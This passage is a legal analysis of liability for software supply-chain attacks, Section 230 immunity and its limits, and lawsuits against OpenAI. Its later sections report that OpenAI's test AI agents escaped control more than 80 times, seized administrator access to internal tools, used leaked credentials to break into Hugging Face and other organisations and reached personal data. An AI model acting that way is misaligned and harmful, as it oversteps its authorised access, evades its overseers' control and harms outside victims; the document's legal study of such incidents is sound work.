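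One argument for holding companies liable, rather than the maintainers of the open-source packages they use, is that the companies get the savings. Choi cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. A company that saves so much can afford to check what it uses, buy insurance or pay a maintainer to improve a package. The maintainer receives nothing for each extra user, so liability would make a popular package a growing personal risk, and the sensible response would be to delete it. When one programmer withdrew 17 lines of JavaScript from npm in 2016, software projects around the world stopped working until npm restored the code.

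Volunteers are also badly placed to respond to a threat of damages. According to figures in Choi's article, about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer each. Few of these maintainers have insurance or many assets, so a lawsuit would seldom compensate the victims.

Choi objects that firms cannot realistically inspect everything they install and that a package's maintainer usually understands it best. This is a strong reason not to put the whole duty on users, but a weaker reason to sue volunteers, since a company that cannot inspect a package can still pay someone who understands it. A legislature could also require hosting sites to run more checks without making individual contributors liable.

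The commission's rule also has gaps. It covers known flaws, but the malicious code in LiteLLM was new when companies installed it. It applies to firms that supply software to others, but Mercor was the victim of software it used itself. An exemption for volunteers would not have affected either case against LiteLLM's maker, because BerriAI is a startup with outside investors that gives software away as part of its business, and Aqua sells security products. Under a long-standing principle of American tort law, a manufacturer that gives away a product in the course of its business is as liable as if it had sold it. A law could exempt unpaid maintainers and still apply that principle to companies, so the exemption should depend on whether the publisher is running a business rather than on whether the code is free.

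### Whether users could have caught the March release

Holding companies responsible for the packages they install makes sense only if they could have protected themselves against the tampered LiteLLM releases. The releases were available for 40 minutes according to LiteLLM, or about two and a half hours according to PyPI, whose account is more reliable.

Few companies could have found the malware by reading the code. A team responsible for one application with 1,500 changes a year would have to check about six every working day. FutureSearch found the malware only because it caused a crash, and the first user report took 79 minutes to reach PyPI. A rule that required every company to find such malware within 40 minutes would in practice be strict liability.

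But companies could have avoided the malware without detecting it. Pinning an older version or waiting three days to install the new one would have protected them at little cost. A court could reasonably ask why a company holding thousands of passports let a server install software released that morning.

A legal standard that required companies to wait before installing new releases would need exceptions for urgent fixes, and the delay would protect nobody if every company waited and no one else examined the releases. Security firms and registries scan new packages, but they missed the March malware for more than an hour.

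A three-day delay would not have stopped the back door in XZ Utils either. It went out in late February 2024, and Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found it about five weeks later while investigating why some logins had become half a second slower. Most companies escaped because the widely used versions of Linux adopt new releases slowly. A company that had waited a month before installing the update would have had a good defence to a negligence claim, and its customers would have had to seek compensation from someone further up the chain.

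## Platform immunity in software, AI and social media cases

If a victim of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 sued PyPI for hosting them, PyPI would probably raise a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects social media companies from most lawsuits over their users' posts. Meta raised the same defence in Los Angeles and New Mexico in 2026 and lost both cases, in which the plaintiffs sued over the design of the platforms rather than the posts on them. Some victims of software and AI failures could make a similar argument, while others would not need to because Section 230 does not cover the firm that harmed them.

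### The three conditions for immunity

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally the publisher of its users' messages, partly because its staff removed offensive ones. A service that removed nothing would have been safer from lawsuits. Congress reversed that incentive a year later with Section 230, the United States Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its central sentence forbids courts to treat an online service (an "interactive computer service" in the statute's words) or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. A defendant has to meet three conditions to be immune:

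- **Online service:** The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service. The definition covers almost any system that gives many users access to a server.
- **Publisher or speaker:** The claim would hold the defendant responsible as the publisher or speaker of the information.
- **Someone else's content:** Another person supplied the information. A company that is responsible even "in part" for creating or developing it is not immune.

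Most disputes concern the second condition. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the ruling against Meta, uses a test from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Under that test, immunity depends on whether the duty the defendant allegedly broke comes from its role as a publisher. The Ninth Circuit set out the test in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a case that arose after Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her. She could not sue Yahoo for failing to remove them, because removing posts is a publisher's job. But she could sue over an employee's promise to remove them, because anyone who makes a promise may have to keep it.

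A platform normally keeps its immunity even after being warned about harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to America Online, but more posts appeared and he received a stream of death threats. A federal appeals court held that the company was immune even after his complaint, reasoning that a service liable after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about.

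A separate part of Section 230 protects services that block material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied it to reject a suit by a company whose program Kaspersky's antivirus software had treated as malware. A registry that removes a suspicious package in good faith therefore faces little risk of liability to the package's maintainer.

Section 230 has exceptions for intellectual property, communications privacy, some sex-trafficking claims and federal criminal law. Under the exception for federal criminal law, prosecutors could charge a registry's managers if they knowingly helped a gang distribute malware. Victims could not use the same exception to bring the civil claim that the CFAA allows. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the exception covers prosecutions but not private suits under criminal statutes. The exception also doesn't cover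 state criminal law, which 47 state attorneys general asked Congress to add in 2013.

Section 230 also does not protect a company's own statements. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that jurors in a separate case found Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy. A software firm that advertised security it did not have would be just as exposed to liability.

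### Suing over design

The social media cases build on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles an hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of the men argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving.

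The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply. The parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and Snap could have removed the filter without changing anything its users posted. The third condition also failed because Snap itself had created the filter and the reward system. The parents did not need to rely on any message anyone had sent.

In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley sued, saying she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her suit concerned features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to a feed, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* quotes a pretrial ruling in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl separated the effect of infinite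 scroll from the content it led users to see.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3m in compensation, of which Meta owed 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1m against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Meta's share of the total was therefore $4.2m.

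A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta misled the state's young people about the risks of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375m in total. That part of the case concerned Meta's statements and omissions about its products. A second trial, held without a jury, was a harder test of Section 230. It addressed whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public.

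On 6 August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that they were. He compared the platforms to a factory whose pollution was the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children. Citing *Lemmon* among other rulings, he rejected immunity because the state wanted to hold Meta responsible for its features, not for other people's content. Meta must also pay $567m into a fund to reduce the harm, $420m of it for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan, but the judge cut it to five years and reduced the sum because other companies shared the blame.

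Critics think the distinction between design and content is false. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) imagines an Instagram on which every post is a video of paint drying. It would have the same infinite scroll and notifications, but nobody would become addicted. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that if plaintiffs can sue over how a service is designed, "they will always do so". *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026) reports that Meta argued to Judge Kuhl after the verdict that Kaley had been addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms.

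The paint-drying example is good evidence that the features do harm only in combination with content. But the Ninth Circuit's test depends on what the defendant would have to do to avoid liability, and Meta could turn off autoplay without removing any posts. Goldman's better answer is that choosing how to arrange and present material is a large part of what publishers do. *Lemmon* does not settle the point, because speeding is dangerous regardless of what a driver posts.

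Appeals courts have not settled it either. Kuhl rejected the Section 230 defence again on 9 June when she refused a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta appealed in July. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that YouTube also planned to appeal and that Meta would challenge the New Mexico verdict as well.

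In the federal courts, Meta and TikTok tried to appeal before trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit held that they could not, because Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court avoided deciding whether the defence applied. A company that loses an early ruling on Section 230 must therefore go through a full trial before it can appeal. This gives plaintiffs leverage in settlement talks, because immunity is valuable largely as a way to end a case cheaply.

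The court also refused to postpone the trial of 29 states' claims against Meta. Meta agreed partway through that trial to pay up to $17.1bn and change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. In the autumn, Meta and Snap settled with the plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* and *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. These settlements show that the threat of design claims is expensive, but they set no precedent. A software company facing a design claim could still persuade a court that the trial judges were wrong.

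### A registry that hosted a malicious package

A registry is likely to be immune when an attacker's package harms someone, because the registry runs an online service and the attacker supplied the package. The victim would fault the registry for not screening the package or removing it sooner, both of which are a publisher's tasks.

In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a federal appeals court held America Online immune from a claim over malware sent by a user. Someone in a chat room had sent John Green a program that froze his computer, and he sued the company for failing to stop it. The court rejected the argument that malware is a machine and not "information", pointing out that dictionaries define information to include signals.

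*Diep v. Apple* (2024) is even closer to a registry's position. Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store, believing it was a well-known cryptocurrency wallet, but it was a fake that stole her money. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim, even though Apple reviews apps before listing them, which PyPI does not do with packages. Section 230 did not bar her consumer protection claims over Apple's statements that the store was safe, but those claims failed for other reasons. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

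The victim could try to follow *Lemmon* and argue that the registry was badly designed, for example because it let people install a release minutes after its upload. The paint-drying objection is much stronger here than against Kaley, because instant release would harm nobody if no package on PyPI were malicious. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on a dating app to send about 1,100 strangers to his home and workplace. A federal appeals court rejected the man's claim that the app lacked basic safety features, because those features mattered only for stopping the false profiles. The law firm Husch Blackwell considers it an open question whether the theory from Kaley's case extends to other software.

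A claim that the registry failed to warn its users has better prospects. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), two men used a networking site for models to find women, lured them to fake auditions and raped them. The site's owner allegedly knew about the men. The Ninth Circuit let a victim sue for failure to warn because the owner could have warned users without removing or even checking any post. But in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the same court barred such a claim because the company knew only of a general danger, not of particular attackers.

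By analogy, a registry that knows only that criminals upload malware would be immune, but it might lose that immunity if it confirmed that a specific release was malicious and didn't warn the people who installed it when it could have. Such a warning matters even after the registry removes the package, because thieves often use stolen keys for days afterward. The argument could still fail, however. According to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026), the social media companies contend that Section 230 also bars failure-to-warn claims, and the Ninth Circuit's August ruling did not resolve that question.

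### A registry whose own account security failed

In both attacks on LiteLLM, the attackers used access they had stolen elsewhere. The registry would have a weaker claim to immunity if a flaw in its own login system let a stranger publish under a maintainer's name. Its immunity would then be open to dispute and would probably depend on who sued.

The maintainer has the better claim. Any company that holds accounts has to protect them, whether or not it publishes anything, and the maintainer would have been harmed as soon as the stranger got into the account. A 2021 ruling on the video-meeting service Zoom supports this. Strangers had broken into meetings and, in some, displayed abusive or pornographic material. A federal judge in California held that users could not sue Zoom over how offensive the material was, but that Section 230 did not bar claims about Zoom's security that did not depend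 on that material.

*Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024) is a less favorable precedent for the firms that installed the malware. Criminals had hijacked popular YouTube channels and used them to show videos in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak seemed to promise to double any bitcoin that viewers sent. Wozniak and some of the viewers sued. A California appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of their claims, including one for negligent security, because the harm came from the videos. A registry could similarly argue that its faulty login harmed users only through a package that somebody else wrote.

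The court gave the *Wozniak* plaintiffs a second chance on their allegation that YouTube had kept its verification badges on the hijacked channels, because it thought the badges might count as YouTube's own content. Registries make similar statements. PyPI, for example, marks some project details as verified. If a registry wrongly displayed such a mark beside a tampered release, users could sue over it, but they would have to show that they relied on the mark, and few could because automatic installers don't read badges.

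The third condition might also fail if the intruder broke into the registry's own servers and replaced a file. Section 230 covers information "provided by" someone else, and it would be a stretch to say that the intruder had provided the file to the registry. Courts have rarely had to decide this question.

### A vendor that shipped a compromised component

Section 230 would almost certainly not protect a vendor that built a tampered package into its own product, because its customers would be suing it as the product's maker or seller, just as the parents in *Lemmon* sued Snap. If the customers run the program on their own machines, the vendor may not be providing the kind of online service that Section 230 covers.

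The vendor's defence that somebody else wrote the malicious code would satisfy only the third condition. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a similar defence for physical goods. A headlamp from an outside seller on Amazon's website had allegedly set fire to a house, and Amazon argued that it had only published the seller's listing. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the claim was about the sale of a defective headlamp, not the content of the listing.

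BerriAI would have the same difficulty over the October release. Its own pipeline built the tampered version and published it under the company's name. A claimant would argue that BerriAI failed to disable a stolen key, which has nothing to do with editing other people's content. BerriAI would have a slightly better argument over the March releases, since the thieves seem to have uploaded them directly to PyPI. But PyPI hosted those files, and the complaint against BerriAI would still be that it mishandled its credentials.

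Some vendors sell an application and also run a store for add-ons by outside programmers. They would be in a manufacturer's position for the application and a registry's position for the add-ons.

### An AI developer whose agent broke into a company

Immunity is weakest for the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI would probably meet none of the three conditions. OpenAI was running the agents in a private test, not offering them to the public as an online service. Hugging Face would complain that the agents broke into its servers, not that OpenAI published something. And OpenAI's own models generated the commands the agents used.

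A developer would have a slightly stronger argument for immunity if a customer had given an agent a malicious program to run, because the program would then be someone else's content. But the claim would still concern what the agent did to the victim's computers, so the second condition would not be met.

Whether Section 230 protects AI output is harder to determine when the harm comes from words. The statute's definition of an online service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a developer could argue that a chatbot merely digests other people's writing. But at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry goes beyond those activities and would not be protected. The court's decision did not address AI. Senator Ron Wyden and former Representative Chris Cox, who wrote Section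 230, have said that it does not cover generative AI.

Few courts have ruled on whether Section 230 protects AI developers, partly because developers have been reluctant to rely on it. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free speech grounds and did not argue Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, and the parties settled in January 2026. OpenAI did list Section 230 among its defences to a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT.

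A court might uphold the immunity defence if a chatbot copied a false statement word for word from a website and identified the source, because the statement would still be someone else's. The defence becomes less plausible as the model writes more of the content itself. It is least plausible for an agent that works out how to enter another company's network, writes the code and runs it.

### How the software and AI cases differ from the social media cases

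Even without Section 230 in the way, a software victim would have a harder case than Kaley's for several reasons, starting with the type of harm. Kaley sued over her mental health, and courts allow damages for personal injury. Most of the losses in the 2026 software attacks were financial, so the economic loss rule would block many negligence claims. New Mexico did not need to show an injury of its own to collect the $375m penalty because it was enforcing a statute, but a company that has lost money to malware does not have that power.

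Causation is hard to prove in both kinds of case, for opposite reasons. Teenagers become depressed for many reasons, and Meta said that nobody can link teen mental health to a single app. The Los Angeles jury needed to find only that negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court likewise held that a cause need not be the only one, and that Meta could not avoid liability by showing that YouTube and TikTok had also contributed. The court relied on a California case in which several companies had promoted lead paint.

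Forensic teams can sometimes establish which file ran on which machine and when, but the victim often cannot tell which of two suppliers leaked a key. The rule about shared causes does not help much, since it covers cases where both defendants contributed. An older California case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), might help more. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye and could not prove whose shot it was. The court made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. A company that lost its keys through either Trivy or LiteLLM could argue for the same treatment, but it would have to show that both Aqua and BerriAI had been careless and had owed it a duty.

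The First Amendment gives platforms a second defence that many software firms lack. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and ranks posts. That helps platforms such as Meta under the First Amendment but can hurt them under Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video. A federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, they could not also be somebody else's content, and it allowed part of the case to proceed.

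Computer code can be speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. An AI agent that uses a stolen password is not expressing anything that the First Amendment protects. A registry might have a real free speech argument against a law that required it to approve code before publication, since programmers use code to communicate ideas.

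Criminals also play a different part in the social media and software cases. Kaley's claim did not depend on any crime, but New Mexico's did, because some of the harm came from adults who exploited children. The state had evidence that Meta's systems had connected those adults with children. An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. A jury could see that as the company helping a crime, even if unintentionally. PyPI and BerriAI did nothing comparable to direct malware to its victims, and neither had anything to gain from its spread. A software claimant needs evidence that the firm ignored a specific warning, such as the exposed key that BerriAI's staff had listed for cancellation.

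The last difference is how far contracts protect the defendant. Meta's users accept its terms of service, but a child can usually cancel a contract, and residents' agreements do not bind a state that sues to enforce its own laws. Software companies' customers are mostly businesses, and courts usually hold businesses to the liability limits they accepted.

### Claims that fail without immunity

Section 230 only blocks claims created by other laws, so when it does not apply, the victim must still prove every part of the claim. In the headlamp case, Amazon lost its immunity argument but still won because Maryland law did not treat it as the seller. In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia without relying on Section 230. The radio host Mark Walters had sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it, and the judge found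 that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) suggests that suing a registry would be difficult. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had helped the group by hosting its posts. The court did not consider Section 230. It held unanimously that the companies were not liable for aiding the attack, because they had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had merely failed to stop the group from using it. The claim was for knowingly assisting a crime. A negligence claim would be different, but a registry defending one would certainly cite the court's view that communication services have no general duty to cut off customers who misuse them.

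A plaintiff in Hugging Face's position is the least likely to have its claim blocked by Section 230, but it would still need a law that holds developers liable for what their agents do.

### Bills to exclude AI or repeal Section 230

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have removed a service's immunity when the conduct behind a claim involved the service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, warning that Congress should not rush into a measure that could hold back American AI.

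Supporters of such bills argue that Congress protected social media companies too early and should not repeat the mistake. When senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee published a statement by Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Billen blamed Congress for "shielding companies from all accountability under Section 230" and noted that many of the same firms now build AI. His claim overstates the protection, given the exceptions and the verdicts of 2026. His point about timing is stronger, because lawsuits over social media took more than two decades to produce those verdicts. Explicitly excluding AI from Section 230 would spare victims years of argument over what a chatbot "digests".

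The exclusion would change little for attacks by AI agents, because immunity is very unlikely to apply to them anyway, but it could do more harm to registries. If a registry used a language model to summarise packages or check them for malware, an attacker's victims could argue that the conduct behind their claim involved generative AI. The registry might then reduce its legal risk by no longer using the model, even if the model caught most of the malicious packages. Congress could avoid this by removing immunity only for what an AI system itself writes or does.

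Other senators want to repeal all of Section 230. In December 2025, Dick Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would end it two years after becoming law. They argue that a deadline would force technology companies to negotiate over a replacement, and that firms worth trillions of dollars no longer need a protection that Congress designed for a young industry. Victims would still have to prove their cases if the section were repealed.

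Wyden and Cox opposed a similar proposal from House leaders in 2024. Without Section 230, courts might return to the Prodigy rule, under which a service takes on more risk by checking what its users post. Opponents also fear that services would delete lawful material as soon as someone threatened to sue. Goldman warned after the 2026 verdicts that changes to social media "will almost certainly harm many other communities" that rely on it and had no voice in the trials, as Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* reports.

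In software supply chains, repealing Section 230 would mostly affect registries, since vendors and AI developers have little immunity to lose. The charity that runs PyPI could respond by checking releases more carefully, but it could also delay every release, shut out new contributors or close the registry. A large company such as Microsoft, which owns npm, could afford the checks and the lawyers. If Congress wants registries to do more, it could keep the immunity for uploads in general but remove it for a registry that continues to distribute a release after confirming that it is malicious.

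### The EU's hosting exemption

European law already works roughly like that. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting service is not liable for what its users store unless it knows that the material is illegal. In a claim for damages, knowing of facts that made the illegality apparent is enough. Once the service knows, it must quickly remove the material or block access to it. The Act also requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal material, and it forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users upload. A host doesn't lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material, so the Act avoids the problem in the Prodigy case.

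In March, PyPI removed the malicious releases 73 minutes after the first user report. A European court would probably consider that quick, since someone had to confirm the code was malicious. If a registry ignored a clear and detailed report for a week, it would lose the exemption for later downloads. In the US, *Zeran* suggests that the same registry would still be immune.

The exemption may not be available to every registry, because EU law limits it to services normally provided for payment. A registry that a company runs as part of its business clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a charity's free registry does. The exemption covers only what users store, so, like Section 230, it would not protect a vendor's own product or the actions of a developer's AI agents. A host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national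 law that covers the loss.

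## Whether a developer answers for what its AI agents do

Section 230 would almost certainly not protect OpenAI from a suit over the attack on Hugging Face, so the outcome would depend on whether the law makes OpenAI responsible for what its agents did. Two lawsuits in San Francisco now raise that question. A small non-profit filed one on 29 September 2026, and the state of California filed the other on 16 November. Hugging Face is not a party to either. No judge appears to have ruled in either case, and OpenAI disputes both.

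### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the non-profit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC thought this was the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

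LASST relies mainly on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. As Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out, it alleges that OpenAI:

- knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused them "to be accessed"
- took or used data from them without permission
- introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code

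Section 502's wording on causing access suits a company that starts software and leaves it to run unattended. The CFAA's main break-in offences have no such wording. But section 502 also requires that the defendant acted knowingly, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked.

LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). As evidence, it cites a series of warnings. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, an internal tool that held copies of software packages. On 26 June they took administrator control of the tool. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents quickly built a new message board. On 10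 July they began using leaked Hugging Face credentials. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim as OpenAI knowing that hundreds of agents were "running amok".

These dates are good evidence that OpenAI should have expected another escape. They are weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, or deliberately avoided finding out. The repairs of 5 July show that staff knew something had gone badly wrong, but also suggest that they thought they had fixed it.

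LASST's second argument does not depend on knowledge. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones, and LASST argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make other people bear the harm from its unsafe decisions, which economists would call an external cost. The argument's weakness is that California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, while others require a link to a policy the legislature has already adopted. Section 502 might supply that link.

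### Suing without being the victim

Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under section 502. LASST is neither, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. Since voters changed that law in 2004, a private plaintiff has also had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice.

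LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court accepted a similar loss, the more than 200 hours the association's staff had spent helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy on referrals. It held that such time counts if an organisation spends it defending an existing mission rather than preparing the lawsuit.

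LASST's case for standing is weaker. OpenAI can argue that LASST already briefs regulators about dangerous technology, so the attack changed the subject of its work without adding to its costs. LASST would probably lose on this point in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". California's courts do not have to follow that ruling when they apply state law.

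LASST does not seek damages, which are unavailable to it under the Unfair Competition Law. A private plaintiff can get only an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money or property that the defendant took, and OpenAI took nothing from LASST. The group therefore wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models.

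As worded, that order might change little. The law already forbids OpenAI from knowingly breaking into computers, and an escape that nobody at the company noticed would not breach the order. A judge could do more by requiring OpenAI to watch its agents continuously and stop a test as soon as they reach the internet. LASST also asks for a ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, and for any other relief the court thinks proper, so the judge could issue such an order.

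### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing the same two OpenAI entities for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). He does not have to show that the state lost anything.

The unfair competition claim is partly about what OpenAI told the public. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, but removed safeguards from the models, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. This claim largely avoids the question of who is responsible for an agent, because people at OpenAI made the promises. The state would have to show that the statements were likely to mislead. OpenAI could reply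 that describing its safeguards is different from guaranteeing that they will work.

In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's experiments. The claim is hard to establish because a public nuisance has to affect a right that everyone shares, while the known intrusions harmed particular organisations and only put everyone else at risk.

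Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465m opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not want nuisance law to regulate the sale of products. California's claim against OpenAI is in one respect more traditional than either, because OpenAI was carrying out the dangerous activity itself, on its own computers, like a factory whose waste leaks into a river.

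OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office that agents it was testing had escaped its control more than 80 times. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, a figure also reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (Yildirim, 2026).

Rijo points out that Bonta's press release refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", but Bonta's complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders, like the one on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby language, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among the known cases. In another case, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI keeps its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens more organisations about intrusions by its agents. In some of these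 intrusions, the agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

The dates when OpenAI discovered the escapes matter more to the Hugging Face claim than the total. An escape discovered in September could not have warned OpenAI about what happened in July, as one noticed in June would have. Late discoveries still help the state because they suggest that OpenAI was not watching its agents closely.

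California wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and the surrender of any profits from the unlawful practices. It also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

### How a court would count violations

If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each of the two defendants would face a penalty of $200,000, or $400,000 in total. That total is less than a millionth of OpenAI's value, which was about $500bn in October 2025, based on Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% being worth about $135bn.

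But the Unfair Competition Law does not define a violation, and California's courts have chosen different units to suit different cases:

- **People:** In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), which concerned door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the state's supreme court counted the customers who had heard the false sales pitch.
- **Days:** In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), an appeals court upheld penalties of $6.8m that the trial judge had based on the number of days the retailer used misleading price comparisons.
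- **Communications:** In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302m over misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 deceptive communications.

If a judge counted each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as a violation, the penalty would reach $1.75m per defendant, which is still trivial for OpenAI. Counting each person OpenAI misled could produce a far larger sum. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to the complaint. If a million Californians had seen misleading statements about OpenAI's testing, the maximum penalty would be $2.5bn per defendant.

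California is unlikely to recover anything close to that. It would need evidence of how many people saw the statements, and few ChatGPT users read about how OpenAI contains its experiments. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeals court struck out about $42m of penalties because the state could not show what the company's salespeople had said to doctors. The $2,500 is also the maximum. The judge, who would decide this without a jury, must consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and how much the defendant can afford.

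OpenAI's largest financial risk comes from what it said about its tests, although the danger came from how it ran them. This creates a poor incentive, because a developer could reduce its exposure to penalties by saying less about safety without making its tests safer. An injunction on how OpenAI tests its models would address the danger more directly.

### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the attack on Hugging Face "a serious incident" and said the company had taken a series of actions in response, but described LASST's suit as "completely without merit". He gave no argument for that conclusion, but OpenAI's case will probably rest on the doubts about standing and knowledge.

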